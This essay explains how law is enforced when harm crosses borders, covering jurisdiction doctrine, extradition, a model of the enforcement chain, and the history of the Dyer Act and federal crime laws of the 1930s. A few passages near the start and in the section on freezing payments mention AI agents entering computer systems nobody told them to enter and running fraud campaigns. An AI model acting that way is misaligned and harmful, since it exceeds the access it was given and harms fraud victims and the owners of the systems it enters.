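# Who Should Enforce the Law When AI-Enabled Harm Crosses Borders

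## What does enforcing a law across a border require?

Enforcing a law means discovering that someone has broken it, identifying that person, gathering proof, and then imposing a penalty or stopping the conduct. Most legal systems divide this work by territory, so that a police force, a prosecutor and a court each serve one city, state or country. Harm that crosses a border is harder to deal with this way, because the victim, the offender, the evidence and the money may each fall under a different authority. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds new versions of the problem. Criminals use AI to clone voices and run frauds at a distance. An AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a goal by taking many actions with little human direction, can break into a computer abroad. A developer in one country can release a model that people use worldwide. But most of the rules for deciding who should act are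 much older than AI.

In an online fraud, the victim may be in one country, the caller in a second, the server in a third and the bank account in a fourth. In 2022 a German couple went to the police because they could not withdraw their money from a fake online trading platform. *Police seize over 100 servers linked to investment fraud* (Markovic, 2026) reports that investigators traced suspected call centres to Albania, Kosovo and North Macedonia, and the websites to a company in Cyprus and Israel that allegedly supplied several criminal groups. In a separate fraud with victims in 23 countries, the money moved mainly through Lithuanian accounts, according to Digital Watch's *European action targets major cryptocurrency investment scam*.

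Prosecutors in Itzehoe, a town in northern Germany, led the couple's case but could not simply send German officers to search a call centre in Kosovo. Authorities from seven jurisdictions took part in the raids of 3 November 2026, about four years after the complaint, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol aids fraud crackdown exposing €4m investment scam in 50 countries* (2026). The authorities searched 17 locations and arrested seven people, whom Germany now wants to try.

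### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's lawful authority over people, property and conduct, and lawyers divide it into three kinds. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to make laws that apply to conduct, including some conduct abroad. Adjudicative jurisdiction is a court's authority to decide a case against a particular person or company. American courts, for example, ask whether an absent defendant has "minimum contacts" with the place where the court sits. Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to arrest, search, seize or compel, and it normally stops at the border unless the other state consents.

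A state can have one kind of jurisdiction and lack another. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter of a handbook for judges, gives the example of an American court that has properly applied American law to a properly summoned defendant but can't collect from the defendant's property abroad, because the United States may not seize it there. Germany was in a similar position in the trading fraud. Its law covered the deception, which emptied a German couple's savings, and its courts could try the suspects once they arrived, but it depended on others to get them there.

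The classic statement of the border rule comes from a dispute over a collision at sea. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* hit the Turkish coal ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas and cut it in two, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, to come ashore to testify, and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds. France argued that Turkey could not prosecute him without a rule of international law giving it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it could prosecute as long as no rule of international law prohibited it.

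The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations-era court in The Hague, which decided for Turkey in 1927 on its president's casting vote. On enforcement, the judges held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another state's territory without a permissive rule from custom or treaty. They gave states more freedom in lawmaking, holding that a state acting at home may apply its laws and courts to events abroad unless a specific rule forbids it. They found no rule against treating an offence as committed where its effects fall, and the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, which they likened to Turkish territory.

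Turkey was able to arrest Demons because he was already in Constantinople. If the *Lotus* had turned back to Marseille, Turkey would have had the same right to punish him but no lawful way to arrest him. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes attached this condition to a similar rule in *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), a US Supreme Court decision that the American Society of International Law quotes. He wrote that a state may punish a person for harmful acts done outside it "if the state should succeed in getting him within its power".

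Later practice has moved away from the generous half of the *Lotus* judgment. In an annex to its 2006 report, the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that studies and codifies international law, listed the principles by which states now justify reaching conduct abroad. Three do most of the work:

- Territory: the conduct took place, wholly or in substantial part, inside the country.
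- Effects: the conduct took place elsewhere but had a substantial effect inside the country.
- Nationality: the person or company that acted belongs to the country.

States also claim authority on more disputed grounds: over attacks on their nationals abroad, over threats to their vital interests, and over a few crimes, such as piracy and genocide, that any state may punish. The limits of the effects ground are still unsettled. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary by American lawyers, includes conduct that "is intended to have" a substantial effect. The text of its successor, which H2O's *Territorial Principle* reproduces for law students, mentions only conduct that has such an effect. On a literal reading, a failed hacking attempt from abroad would be covered by the older wording but not the newer.

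These grounds overlap widely. The fake trading platforms had potential victims in at least 50 countries, each of which might claim jurisdiction by effects, while the places that housed the call centres could claim it by territory. In a fraud like this one, therefore, enough states usually have a right to legislate. The difficulty is the strict half of the *Lotus* judgment, which still applies. The International Law Commission restated that a state may not investigate crimes or arrest suspects on foreign soil without consent. States have sometimes done so anyway, even abducting suspects, and the commission cites the American court cases that followed.

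### Asking another state to act

The judges in the *Lotus* case held that a state may enforce its law in another state's territory only if a rule from custom or treaty permits it. Most of the legal arrangements for cross-border policing are treaties that supply such rules.

Mutual legal assistance is the formal procedure by which one state asks another to gather evidence or freeze assets. A prosecutor drafts a request, a ministry sends it, and a ministry in the other country checks it against local law. Local police or a local court then carry it out. The procedure complies with the *Lotus* rule because the requesting state's officers never exercise power abroad, but a request often takes many months to pass through both bureaucracies.

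In extradition, one jurisdiction hands over a suspect to another for trial or punishment. The state where the suspect is found makes the arrest, and its courts usually decide whether the request meets the treaty's conditions. Many states refuse to extradite their own citizens, though some will prosecute them at home instead. European Union members use a faster procedure among themselves, the European Arrest Warrant, which is why Markovic distinguishes "surrender" from "extradition" when describing the seven arrests.

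Extradition and some forms of assistance commonly require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct is a crime in both the requesting and the requested state. The two laws need not use the same name for the offence, so ordinary fraud easily meets this requirement, but newer offences may not. If one country made it a crime to release an AI model without a safety test and another allowed it, the first could expect little help from the second in arresting the developer.

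Countries that cooperate closely can shorten the exchange of letters. Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, set up two joint investigation teams to investigate the trading fraud. In these teams, investigators from several countries work on one case under a standing agreement and pass evidence to each other directly. Officers still act under the law of the place where they are, and governments can decline to join.

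### Four causes of an enforcement gap

An enforcement gap exists when a harm is unlawful, or many people think it deserves a remedy, but every authority lacks the law, power, capacity or speed to act on it. Fixing one of these problems does little to fix the others.

Sometimes no law applies. If an AI agent enters a computer system that nobody told it to enter, a statute that punishes only people who intend a break-in may not apply to anyone. A legislature can fix that by changing the law. In other cases the law is clear but no authority has power over the person or the server, as when the suspect lives in a state that refuses to cooperate. Creating a new offence won't help then, because the state has to agree to cooperate, willingly or under pressure.

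A more ordinary problem is lack of capacity. A police force may have every power it needs but no one who can trace a cryptocurrency payment. *Fighting Tech-Fueled Crime* (El Khoury, 2025), written by a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, lists under-resourced agencies, outdated systems, jurisdictional barriers and procedural constraints among the obstacles to financial investigations. Procedural constraints lead to the remaining cause, delay. Even when everyone is willing and able to act, the steps together may take longer than the offender needs.

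Real cases are rarely so easy to classify. The European Commission (2026) describes a fraud in which Austrian authorities identified many victims in Vienna around June 2023, asked Albania in April 2024 about an internet address the suspects seemed to be using, and joined raids on three call centres there in April 2026, nearly three years after identifying the victims. Law and authority were evidently available in the end, so the delay came from capacity or procedure, but it is impossible to tell from the dates alone how much of the first ten months was due to understaffing and how much to necessary detective work.

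For organised online scams, Lucente (2026), in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, calls evidence and cross-border cooperation "the binding constraint" and finds that neither keeps pace with criminal markets. The publication, a survey of crime trends for a United Nations research institute, draws together other bodies' assessments and does not measure the four causes against each other. Still, fraud is a crime nearly everywhere, so a lack of laws is unlikely to be the problem.

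### Enforcement as a chain

A punishment needs several things to happen in order. Someone must report the crime. Investigators must then attribute it, that is, work out who did it. They must obtain evidence that a court will accept, and some authority must take the offender into custody. Each stage is worth something only if the ones before it succeeded, so the chance of a sanction is a product:

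**chance of a sanction = reporting × attribution × evidence × custody**

Each factor is a conditional probability. "Custody", for example, is the chance of an arrest once the police have a report, a name and adequate proof. For simplicity, suppose that everyone who reaches the end of the chain is convicted.

The numbers in the table are illustrative, not measurements. They follow 1,000 local crimes and 1,000 cross-border ones through the same four stages.

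| Stage | Local: chance of success | Local: cases left | Cross-border: chance of success | Cross-border: cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 0.3 | 300 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Attribution | 0.6 | 180 | 0.4 | 120 |
| Evidence | 0.8 | 144 | 0.5 | 60 |
| Custody | 0.7 | 101 | 0.2 | 12 |

About 10% of the local crimes end in a sanction, compared with 1.2% of the cross-border ones. The difference builds up over several stages, because a border makes it somewhat harder to identify the offender and to gather evidence, and much harder to take the offender into custody. A case must pass every stage, so the lower chances of success multiply.

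If the penalty is five years in prison, offenders serve an average of about 184 days per local crime and 22 days per cross-border crime, counting crimes for which no one is caught. Doubling the cross-border penalty to ten years would raise the cross-border average to 44 days. An extradition agreement that increased the chance of custody from 0.2 to 0.5 would instead raise it to 55 days, with the penalty still at five years. Matching the local average through longer sentences alone would require a 42-year sentence.

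Improving the weakest stage helps most because it has the most room to improve. Adding 0.1 to the chance of custody raises the final result by half, from 1.2% to 1.8%, while adding 0.1 to the chance of good evidence raises it by only a fifth. An arrest also stops an active offender, whereas a longer sentence does not affect the 988 cases in which nobody is caught. This comparison leaves out cost. If the state where the offender lives will not sign an extradition treaty under any terms, money is better spent on the next weakest stage.

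One of the model's important failings is that its stages interact. Markovic reports that in the trading fraud, material from the first round of arrests and searches led investigators to seven more suspects, and evidence from the second round led them to the website supplier, so custody in one case helped with attribution in the next. Victims may also report more often once they see that reports get results.

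Someone who commits 100 frauds, each with a 1.2% chance of punishment, has about a 70% chance of being punished at least once if those chances are independent, but they probably aren't. If the 0.2 for custody means that one offender in five lives somewhere that will hand them over, the other four will escape punishment however many frauds they commit, and the overall chance falls to about 20%.

Offenders can also choose where to live. Lucente writes that scam operations respond to police pressure mainly by moving to places where governance is weaker. A country that improves its custody figure may therefore push offenders towards a neighbour with a worse one, which would make the total gain smaller than the formula implies.

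The formula also leaves out a lot of useful enforcement. Police can shut down a server or a bank can stop a payment without anyone going to prison, and some of these measures work even when the offender is permanently out of reach.

### The race against the harm

A conviction can come four years late and still be a conviction. A freeze or a block is different, because it works only if it arrives before the harm is complete:

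**time to notice + time to request + time to act < time until the harm is done**

Stopping a stolen payment that has gone abroad depends on the authorities in the country that received it. The FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* sets out how the American authorities try to do this. The victim files a complaint with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, whose Recovery Asset Team checks that the complaint is complete and that the amount meets set thresholds. The team forwards the complaint to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN contacts its counterpart in the receiving country, whose authorities decide what to do under their own law. For a transfer inside the United States, the team can contact the recipient's bank directly.

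FinCEN (2026) tells victims that its intervention is most likely to succeed if they report a wire transfer within 72 hours. Suppose a thief needs 60 hours to empty the receiving account. If the victim notices after 40 hours and officials on both sides need a total of 16 hours to act, they freeze the account with four hours to spare. If the victim notices five hours later, the freeze comes an hour too late and the victim loses everything. A bank that holds suspicious payments for an extra day gives victims and officials more time.

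The method works when there is enough time. FinCEN reports that since 2015 its programme has helped to stop $1.8 billion and recover more than $1 billion for 5,790 American victims, working with 96 foreign jurisdictions. The two sums differ because freezing money and getting it back are separate tasks.

It is harder to judge how much the border itself reduces the share of stolen money that gets frozen. For domestic transfers in 2025, the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* records $507 million frozen out of $833 million, or 61%. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, gives the bureau's total for the year as $679 million out of $1.16 billion. Subtracting the domestic amounts from these totals gives a rate of about 53% for the remaining cases, presumably the international ones, which is a smaller drop than one might expect. However, both rates cover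 only complaints that the team accepted for action, so they leave out most people who noticed too late.

The German couple would have been among those people. The platform showed its customers invented profits, and the operators stalled when customers tried to withdraw money. These tricks delayed discovery until long after a freeze could have helped. Automation may also shorten the time the harm takes. Lucente notes that AI agents are increasingly able to run a whole fraud campaign, from choosing targets to extracting the money, though there is no systematic evidence yet of how widely criminals use them. When harm takes minutes, no request between governments will arrive in time. Only gatekeepers can act fast enough. These are private firms, such as banks, platforms, cloud hosts and AI developers, that already control the account or the machine and can block it themselves.

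### States within a federation

The same problem arises at borders between American states. Holmes's remark about getting the offender "within its power" came in a case where Michigan wanted to try a man for defrauding it, but he was in Illinois. Michigan's police had no more right to arrest him in Chicago than Turkish police would have had in Marseille.

The states of a federation share a common government, which the world lacks. The US Constitution obliges each state to surrender fugitives to the others, and Congress can make an offence federal and send officers who may work on both sides of a state line. Congress used this power when cars made it easy for thieves to leave a sheriff's jurisdiction. The Dyer Act of 1919 made it a federal crime to take a car known to be stolen across a state line. Nations have to get the same results by agreement, which is a weaker remedy. Even the European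 Union, which has shared warrants and freezing orders, relies on national police to carry them out.

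## How did the United States respond when cars carried crime across state lines?

In the early twentieth century, each American city or county paid for its own police, whose powers and funding covered only that area. A thief who drove a stolen car out of town left the jurisdiction of the officers with the strongest reason to look for him. *How Federalism Built the FBI* (Richman and Seo, 2022) finds that local governments were reluctant to pay for larger forces to hunt people who might turn out to be another place's responsibility.

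J. Edgar Hoover, who became director of the Bureau of Investigation (later the FBI) in 1924, described the obstacles a state faced if it pursued a car thief alone. Its investigators had no authority outside the state, it lacked the money to bring in distant witnesses, and it needed hearings and extradition writs to get the suspect back. He also expected local officials to show "a very positive disinclination" to spend money when no prominent local person was involved. Hoover wanted this work for the Bureau and had reason to make the states look helpless, but lawyers outside the Bureau described much the same problems.

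One obstacle was partly a misunderstanding, because most people, including many police officials, thought that an officer who crossed a state line could not arrest anyone. Dean pointed out in a 1934 article, *The Interstate Compact*, that the officer legally became a private person, and that private persons could arrest felons in every state except Texas. In about a third of the states, however, the arrest was lawful only if the suspect was guilty. Officers seldom used this right. If they did and the prisoner refused to go back with them, they had to wait for that state's governor to authorise the return.

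### Insurers as the first investigators

Pursuing a thief was still largely a private responsibility, and insurance companies did much of it. They posted reward notices, usually within about 150 miles of the theft, because early cars on bad roads could not go much farther. A circle of that radius covers about 71,000 square miles, roughly the area of Missouri. If a thief could drive twice as far, the area would quadruple, to slightly more than that of Texas.

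In 1912 a group of insurers set up a clearing house that circulated a single report of all the stolen vehicles they insured, so anyone who found a suspicious car had one list to check. In the enforcement chain, the clearing house helped with reporting and part of attribution, since it could show who owned a car and where it came from. But the insurers could not arrest the driver or compel a witness to testify.

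Some states improved their records with title laws, which put the name and address of each car's owner on file. Nine states had such laws by 1919, according to *The 1919 Dyer Act and the Curbing of Automobile Theft* (2014). States without them became known as dumping grounds for cars stolen in neighbouring states. If that reputation was deserved, title laws gave thieves another reason to take stolen cars across state lines.

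### From an insurer's proposal to a federal crime

In 1918, E. L. Rickards, the manager of the clearing house, and Michael Doyle, who directed a St. Louis insurance company, came up with the idea of a national law against taking stolen cars across state lines. Doyle knew his congressman, Leonidas Dyer, who introduced a bill the following year. Dyer told the House of Representatives that the price of theft insurance had more than doubled in a year for cars costing between $500 and $900, and that owners of cheaper cars could hardly get it. St. Louis is across the Mississippi River from Illinois, and several congressmen remarked that thieves preferred to work near a state line.

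Theft was already a crime in the states, and much of the debate was about whether Congress could punish it too. The International Association of Chiefs of Police was unsure, and suggested that all the states pass the same law instead, a common solution to interstate problems at the time. A uniform law would have removed differences in how the states defined the crime, but a St. Louis detective would still have needed help from Illinois to bring a suspect back.

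Supporters of the bill relied on Congress's power to regulate commerce between the states. Congress had already used this power in the Mann Act of 1910 to ban taking a woman across a state line for prostitution. One congressman argued that if such a trip was interstate commerce, then driving a stolen car into another state for profit must be too. Most of the House agreed. The bill passed Congress in a month and became law on 29 October 1919 without the President's signature.

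The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Dyer Act in *Brooks v. United States* (1925). Rae Brooks, who owned a garage in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, obtained two stolen cars in Sioux City, Iowa, and moved them to Sioux Falls. One belonged to a man from Omaha, Nebraska, so even this small case involved three states. A jury convicted Brooks, and the judge sentenced him to eighteen months in prison. Brooks appealed, arguing mainly that Congress had no power to pass the Act.

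Chief Justice William Howard Taft replied that Congress could punish people for using interstate commerce to spread harm to other states. The Court had already upheld bans on sending diseased livestock, lottery tickets and adulterated food across state lines. But in *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918), it had struck down a ban on shipping goods made by child labour. Taft said that case was different because the goods themselves were harmless, and Congress had really been trying to regulate work in the state that produced them. Moving a stolen car across state lines helped the thief by concealing the trail, taking the car "into another police jurisdiction" and making it easier to sell at a good price.

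The comparison with livestock is imperfect because diseased cattle endanger people in the state they enter, whereas a stolen car mainly harms the owner left behind. Taft addressed this by counting the car's removal to another jurisdiction as an injury to the owner's property rights. In effect, he treated the enforcement gap between the states as a reason for federal power.

### What a prosecutor had to prove

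The U.S. Congress (1919) wrote a short offence. A prosecutor had to prove four things:

- The defendant transported a motor vehicle, or caused someone else to transport it.
- The journey crossed a state or national border.
- Someone had stolen the vehicle.
- The defendant knew that.

The maximum penalty was five years in prison, a fine of $5,000, or both. A companion offence covered anyone who knowingly received, hid or sold a stolen vehicle moving in interstate commerce. Prosecutors could bring the case in any federal district the offender had taken the car through. If he drove from Missouri to Ohio by way of Illinois and Indiana, they could prosecute him in any of the four states.

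State larceny was harder to prove because it traditionally required an intent to deprive the owner of the property permanently. Savitz (1959), in *Automobile Theft*, describes defendants who went free after convincing a court that they had only borrowed a car for a joyride. Under the Dyer Act, the prosecutor did not have to prove that intent, or even that the defendant had stolen the car. It was enough that the defendant knew the car was stolen, which a jury could infer from the circumstances, as the jury did with Brooks.

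The Act did not define "stolen", and courts disagreed about the word for decades. In *United States v. Turley* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a car was stolen if someone took it with criminal intent to deprive the owner of the benefits of ownership, even if the taking was not larceny at common law. This broad definition made it easier to convict people, including many teenagers whom Congress probably did not have in mind. The offence remains in the U.S. Code as *Transportation of stolen vehicles*, which now also covers boats and aircraft and carries a maximum prison term of ten years.

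### A law without an enforcer

Congress did not consider who would enforce the Act. Richman and Seo found that the House came closest to discussing it when one member remarked that a federal grand jury could investigate such thefts. But a grand jury decides whether to bring charges, so someone else would have to patrol roads and trace engine numbers.

Two months after the Act became law, an insurers' detective bureau wrote to the Attorney General to ask how a police officer should make an arrest under it. Another insurance man offered to become an unpaid federal agent so he could chase car thieves himself. The leaders of the clearing house thought enforcement was the job of the US Marshals, who serve the federal courts, and complained of the marshals' "laxity".

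In 1921 Rickards and an official of the Chicago Crime Commission went to see William Burns, then head of the Bureau, and his assistant, Hoover. They agreed that the clearing house would collect information on stolen cars, pass on reports from policyholders and teach investigators its methods. Local police would look out for stolen cars on their normal patrols, and the Bureau would handle inquiries between states. The clearing house also published a reference book of the factory numbers, including secret ones, on each make and model.

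*The 1919 Dyer Act and the Curbing of Automobile Theft* describes what seems to be the same meeting, and adds that the participants decided where to hold trials. The statute gave prosecutors a choice of districts, and the participants chose the one where the police caught the thief. This avoided the cost of moving him, but the owner might have to travel to give evidence.

### How a case worked

Nearly all Dyer Act cases began with local officials. In 1927 a constable in Martinsburg, West Virginia, found an abandoned car with Florida license plates and wrote to the Justice Department. His note reached Hoover, who promised the Bureau's full attention. The constable seems to have found the car on his own, but insurance investigators often led searches for stolen cars and took local police with them.

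Investigators then had to identify the car. A thief could change the number plates, but investigators could use the insurers' reference book to learn where the car's other numbers were. If those numbers matched a theft report, the report showed who owned the car and when and where it had been stolen. Without that information, the police had only a suspicious car and perhaps a driver who said he had bought it.

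The Bureau then had to connect the driver with the theft and the journey. An agent from one field office could interview the car's owner in Florida while an agent from another questioned a garage owner in Georgia. Neither office needed help from distant police chiefs, who did not always give it. In 1927 the police chief of Buffalo, New York, complained to his colleagues that other cities cooperated less with Buffalo than Buffalo did with them.

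Finally, a prosecutor took the case to federal or state court. Hoover said in 1929 that state courts sometimes tried these cases under their own laws, particularly when there was local interest or the witnesses lived nearby. Richman and Seo describe the Bureau as often "packaging" information from several jurisdictions and "gifting" the case back to local authorities. The federal offence gave the Bureau a reason to investigate, even when the conviction was for a state crime.

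The Act also helped with crimes that had little to do with cars. Before bank robbery became a federal offence, a robber who drove a stolen getaway car into another state still broke federal law. Federal agents could pursue him for the car and leave the local prosecutor to charge the robbery.

Richman and Seo call this arrangement "collaborative federalism". Local police gained investigators in other states and kept control of their own departments. The Bureau gained a steady supply of cases, which by 1929 accounted for more than half of its convictions and which it could cite when asking Congress for money. State governments gained much less because the Bureau dealt directly with city and county police.

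The arrangement depended on local officials who wanted the crime solved. In 1923 the Osage Tribal Council asked the Justice Department to investigate a series of murders of tribe members. Some local authorities were complicit in the killings. Burns sent agents to make half-hearted inquiries, largely at the tribe's expense, and the investigation remained inadequate under Hoover. Richman and Seo observe that a serious investigation risked alienating the kind of local officials the Bureau relied on for its car cases.

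### Prohibition without local help

In the same autumn as the Dyer Act, Congress passed the Volstead Act to enforce the national ban on alcohol. Both laws covered matters that local police had usually handled, and federal officers needed local information and manpower to enforce them. Richman and Seo conclude that the Volstead Act failed for lack of local cooperation.

The police had less to gain from enforcing Prohibition than from pursuing car thieves. The owner of a stolen car wanted it back, and usually so did an insurer, so someone reported the crime and helped to solve it. A man who bought illegal whisky did not want to report the seller. Most Prohibition cases would therefore have failed at the first stage of the chain unless officers went looking for them, and a city whose residents wanted to drink had little reason to pay its police to look. The comparison does not isolate the effect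 of cooperation, because Prohibition also created far more offenders than car theft did.

The failure of Prohibition enforcement damaged the reputation of federal law enforcement. In a May 1934 report to President Franklin Roosevelt, his adviser Raymond Moley credited the results of a new kidnapping law with helping to restore federal prestige after the "miserable failure" of the Prohibition agents.

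### Kidnapping and the choice between federal and state officers

The kidnapping law also began in St. Louis. Bomar reports in *The Lindbergh Law* (1934) that the mayor, the police chief and leaders of the Chamber of Commerce formed a committee in 1931 after kidnappers had repeatedly escaped the city's police by crossing state lines. The committee drafted a federal bill. Police chiefs in 501 cities counted 279 kidnappings that year but only 69 convictions. Someone had crossed a state line in 44 of the kidnappings, about 16%, so borders could explain only part of the low number of convictions.

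The bill might have died in committee without the kidnapping of the aviator Charles Lindbergh's infant son in March 1932. The public demanded action, but Congress held back while the child was missing, for fear that a harsh new penalty would endanger him. His body was found less than four miles from his home. The law that Congress then passed would probably not have applied to his case, because nothing showed that the kidnapper had taken him into another state.

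Congress considered two ways to let officers cross state lines. The House Judiciary Committee proposed giving federal powers to state and local officers, with the approval of their governor and the Justice Department. The state would pay for the pursuit. This "state deputy plan" would have let officers pursue suspects across state lines without enlarging the federal force. Opponents said that appointing deputies would take time and that many state constitutions barred anyone from holding state and federal office at once. Some also objected to making states pay to enforce a federal law.

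Attorney General William Mitchell opposed the whole bill. He thought it would be expensive, and he warned that state authorities tended to shift their burden to the federal government as soon as it took jurisdiction. Burns had told Congress something similar about car theft ten years earlier. The committee shared Mitchell's concern, but the House accepted the Senate's simpler bill when further delay threatened to defeat it. The law of June 1932 made it a federal crime to take a kidnapped person across a state line, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment.

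While a victim was missing, prosecutors still had difficulty proving that the kidnapper had crossed a state line. In 1934 Congress added a presumption that he had crossed one if he had not released the victim within seven days, though the defendant could rebut it. Bomar discusses whether this was constitutional, since the courts required a rational connection between the fact proved and the fact presumed. A kidnapper could take a victim a long way in a week, but a week's absence is weak evidence that they crossed a state line.

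By May 1934 federal authorities had investigated 26 interstate kidnappings and brought prosecutions in 24 of them. Bomar contrasts this with the record for 1931, but the figures are not comparable. The 1931 total covered all reported kidnappings, including some that he acknowledges probably involved no ransom, while the later total covered cases that federal officers had taken up. He argues more convincingly that the law helped because local police knew the people and the roads, while Washington had more than three million fingerprint records, which no single city could have collected.

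### The federal crime laws of 1934

The laws on car theft and kidnapping became models for a much larger programme. Stolberg (2011), in *Policing the Twilight Zone*, calls the laws that Roosevelt signed on 18 May 1934 the country's first federal anticrime package. Gregory (2020), in *From War on Crime to Liberal Security State*, argues that Roosevelt's crime policies also helped legitimise national authority, and notes that federal powers grew even as crime rates fell. Gaps in enforcement between states were therefore not the only reason for the new laws, though several were clearly designed to close them.

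| Measure | Problem it addressed | Stage of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Kidnapping law, 1932 | Local police could not follow a case into another state | Attribution and custody |
| Fugitive law, 1934 | Governors could refuse extradition, and witnesses could flee | Custody and evidence |
| Bank robbery law, 1934 | Robbers could escape the only force with power to investigate | Attribution and custody |
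| Stolen property law, 1934 | The Dyer Act covered only vehicles | Attribution and evidence |
| Uniform witness laws, from 1931 | Courts could not summon witnesses from other states | Evidence |
| Pursuit and extradition laws, mid-1930s | Police lost their powers, or waited for paperwork, at the border | Custody |

The fugitive law worked indirectly. Toy and Shepherd, prosecutors in Detroit, explain in *The Problem of Fugitive Felons and Witnesses* that nobody could enforce a state's constitutional duty to surrender fugitives. After Ohio's governor refused Kentucky's demand for a fugitive, the Supreme Court held in 1861 that the federal government had no power to compel him. They admitted that they did not know how often governors abused their discretion to refuse.

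The U.S. Congress (1934) made it a federal crime to leave a state to avoid prosecution for murder, robbery and certain other serious offences. If a robber fled from Detroit to Ohio and the governor of Ohio refused to surrender him, federal officers could arrest him for the flight itself. The law allowed his trial only in the federal district of the original crime, so a federal judge in Ohio could order his removal to Detroit. Removal was quicker than extradition and did not involve the governor. Once the robber was in Michigan, the state could charge him with the robbery.

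The same law applied to people who fled to avoid testifying about a felony. A state could not extradite a witness. In most courts, the prosecutor also could not use written testimony taken elsewhere, because the defendant had a right to confront the witnesses against him. Toy and Shepherd wrote that they had seen murderers escape punishment by persuading the only witness to leave the state.

The bank robbery law applied to any bank that was organised under federal law or belonged to the Federal Reserve System, whether or not the robbers crossed a state line. Agents could therefore start work at once, without having to show that the robbers had left the state. Congress left the state courts free to try the same robberies. *The Structure of Criminal Federalism* treats such overlap as a restraint on federal power, because the federal government can do only a limited amount where the states are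 already active.

Four days later, the *National Stolen Property Act* (1934) extended the Dyer Act to other goods, money and securities. The new offence covered property taken by fraud as well as by theft, and carried up to ten years in prison. It generally applied only to property worth $5,000 or more, which left smaller cases to the states. But prosecutors could add together the values of property listed in one indictment, so a series of smaller shipments might still qualify.

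Congress passed extortion laws to deal with offenders who stayed at home and sent threats across the border. A 1932 law covered threats sent by post, and a 1934 law added threats sent between states by telephone, telegraph or any other means. In 1932 the House and Senate disagreed about where to try the sender of a threatening letter. The House wanted to allow a trial where the letter arrived. The Senate feared that this would force defendants to stand trial far from their witnesses, and insisted on trial where the letter was posted. It made an exception for letters from abroad, because their senders could otherwise have avoided an American trial.

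### Letting the states act across their own borders

Some reformers wanted to address crime across state lines without making more crimes federal. The Constitution allows states to make agreements with one another, called compacts, if Congress consents. Dean counted only eight compacts on criminal matters before 1934, all about boundary waters.

One of these dealt with gambling boats on the Mississippi River. The line between the states of Mississippi and Arkansas ran down the middle of the main channel. If one state banned gambling and the other allowed it, a boat could avoid the ban by crossing the line before the games began. Even if both states banned it, a prosecutor might be unable to prove which side of the line the boat had been on. In 1909 the two states agreed that each could enforce its laws across the whole river. Uniform laws alone, like those the police chiefs had suggested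 for car theft, would not have solved the problem of proof.

In June 1934 Congress gave general consent to interstate compacts on preventing crime and enforcing criminal law. Lawyers disagreed about whether states still had to submit each agreement for approval. Dean thought they did not, because otherwise Congress would merely have issued "a polite invitation" to do what the states could do already.

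Dean also suggested that an officer who chased a suspect across a state line and arrested him should take him before a nearby judge and show either a valid warrant or good grounds for the arrest. The judge would then hand over the prisoner without waiting for the governor. Dean cautioned that a simpler method of return would be easier to abuse.

The states could also pass matching laws without signing a compact. A uniform act of 1931 allowed a court in one state to order a witness to testify in another if the other state had a similar law. A judge first had to find that the testimony was important and that the journey was no more than 1,000 miles. The witness received ten cents a mile, five dollars a day and protection from arrest over earlier matters. Only six states had adopted the act by 1934. Toy and Shepherd thought such laws were weak because a witness who faced only a contempt penalty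 could leave for another state or Canada.

*State Cooperation for Crime-Repression* (Wigmore, 1937) describes a campaign for four uniform state laws on pursuit across state lines, waiver of formal extradition, witnesses, and parole supervision. A state could repeal such a law at any time, so supporters also promoted compacts between states to commit them to the policy for longer. Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico and Wyoming drew up the most ambitious compact in July 1936. Its terms allowed police from one state to enter another, arrest a felon and take him back without extradition.

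Compacts took longer to arrange than federal legislation. A national committee had recommended them in 1921, fifteen years before the four states drew up theirs, whereas Dyer's bill had needed a month. Each state also had to authorise its own participation. Governor Alf Landon of Kansas signed with a written reservation because his state's laws permitted agreements only on summoning witnesses and the custody of prisoners. Once Colorado and Wyoming ratified the compact, a Colorado sheriff would have been able to chase a robber into Wyoming, but not into Kansas.

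## Did federal enforcement reduce car crime, and what did it cost?

The Dyer Act led to thousands of convictions, but there is little good evidence of how many thefts it prevented. In 1921, two years after it became law, an insurance agent counted 10,505,660 cars in the United States. Thieves had stolen 60,145 of them, and 43,664 of those had been recovered. These figures, which Richman and Seo quote, give a recovery rate of 73%. By 1952 the rate was 92%, according to the insurers' figures that Savitz reports. Thefts also fell, from 5.7 per 1,000 cars in 1921 to 4.3 in 1952.

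Hoover used numbers like these to defend the Bureau's budget. At a House hearing in 1926, he mentioned an insurers' report which stated that the latest data on fines and recoveries "prove conclusively" that the Bureau was enforcing the Act. The data may have proved that, but the crime could have kept growing even with energetic enforcement.

### What recoveries and convictions measure

Recovery rates are poor evidence that a law deters theft, because a car can be recovered only after it has been stolen. In Los Angeles, thieves took about 1,300 cars in 1916, three years before the Act, and 85% were recovered. A decade later the recovery rate was 89%, but thieves were taking more than 10,000 cars a year, and the number never recovered had risen from about 200 to at least 1,100. Automobile and American Life's *Automobile Theft and the 1920s City Scene*, which gives these figures, adds that about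 half the city's residents owned a car by 1925, so there were also far more cars to steal.

The high recovery rates probably had as much to do with why people stole cars as with police work. In a Justice Department survey of prisoners in the mid-1960s, which Automobile and American Life (2015) reproduces, 46% of the thefts were for joyriding, 35% for transportation, and only 5% for selling the car. Joyriders usually abandon a car when they have finished with it, and Savitz cites a finding that stolen cars in Chicago almost always turned up within two days. The survey covered only thieves in prison, and professionals may have been better at avoiding arrest, so the true share of thefts for profit was probably higher.

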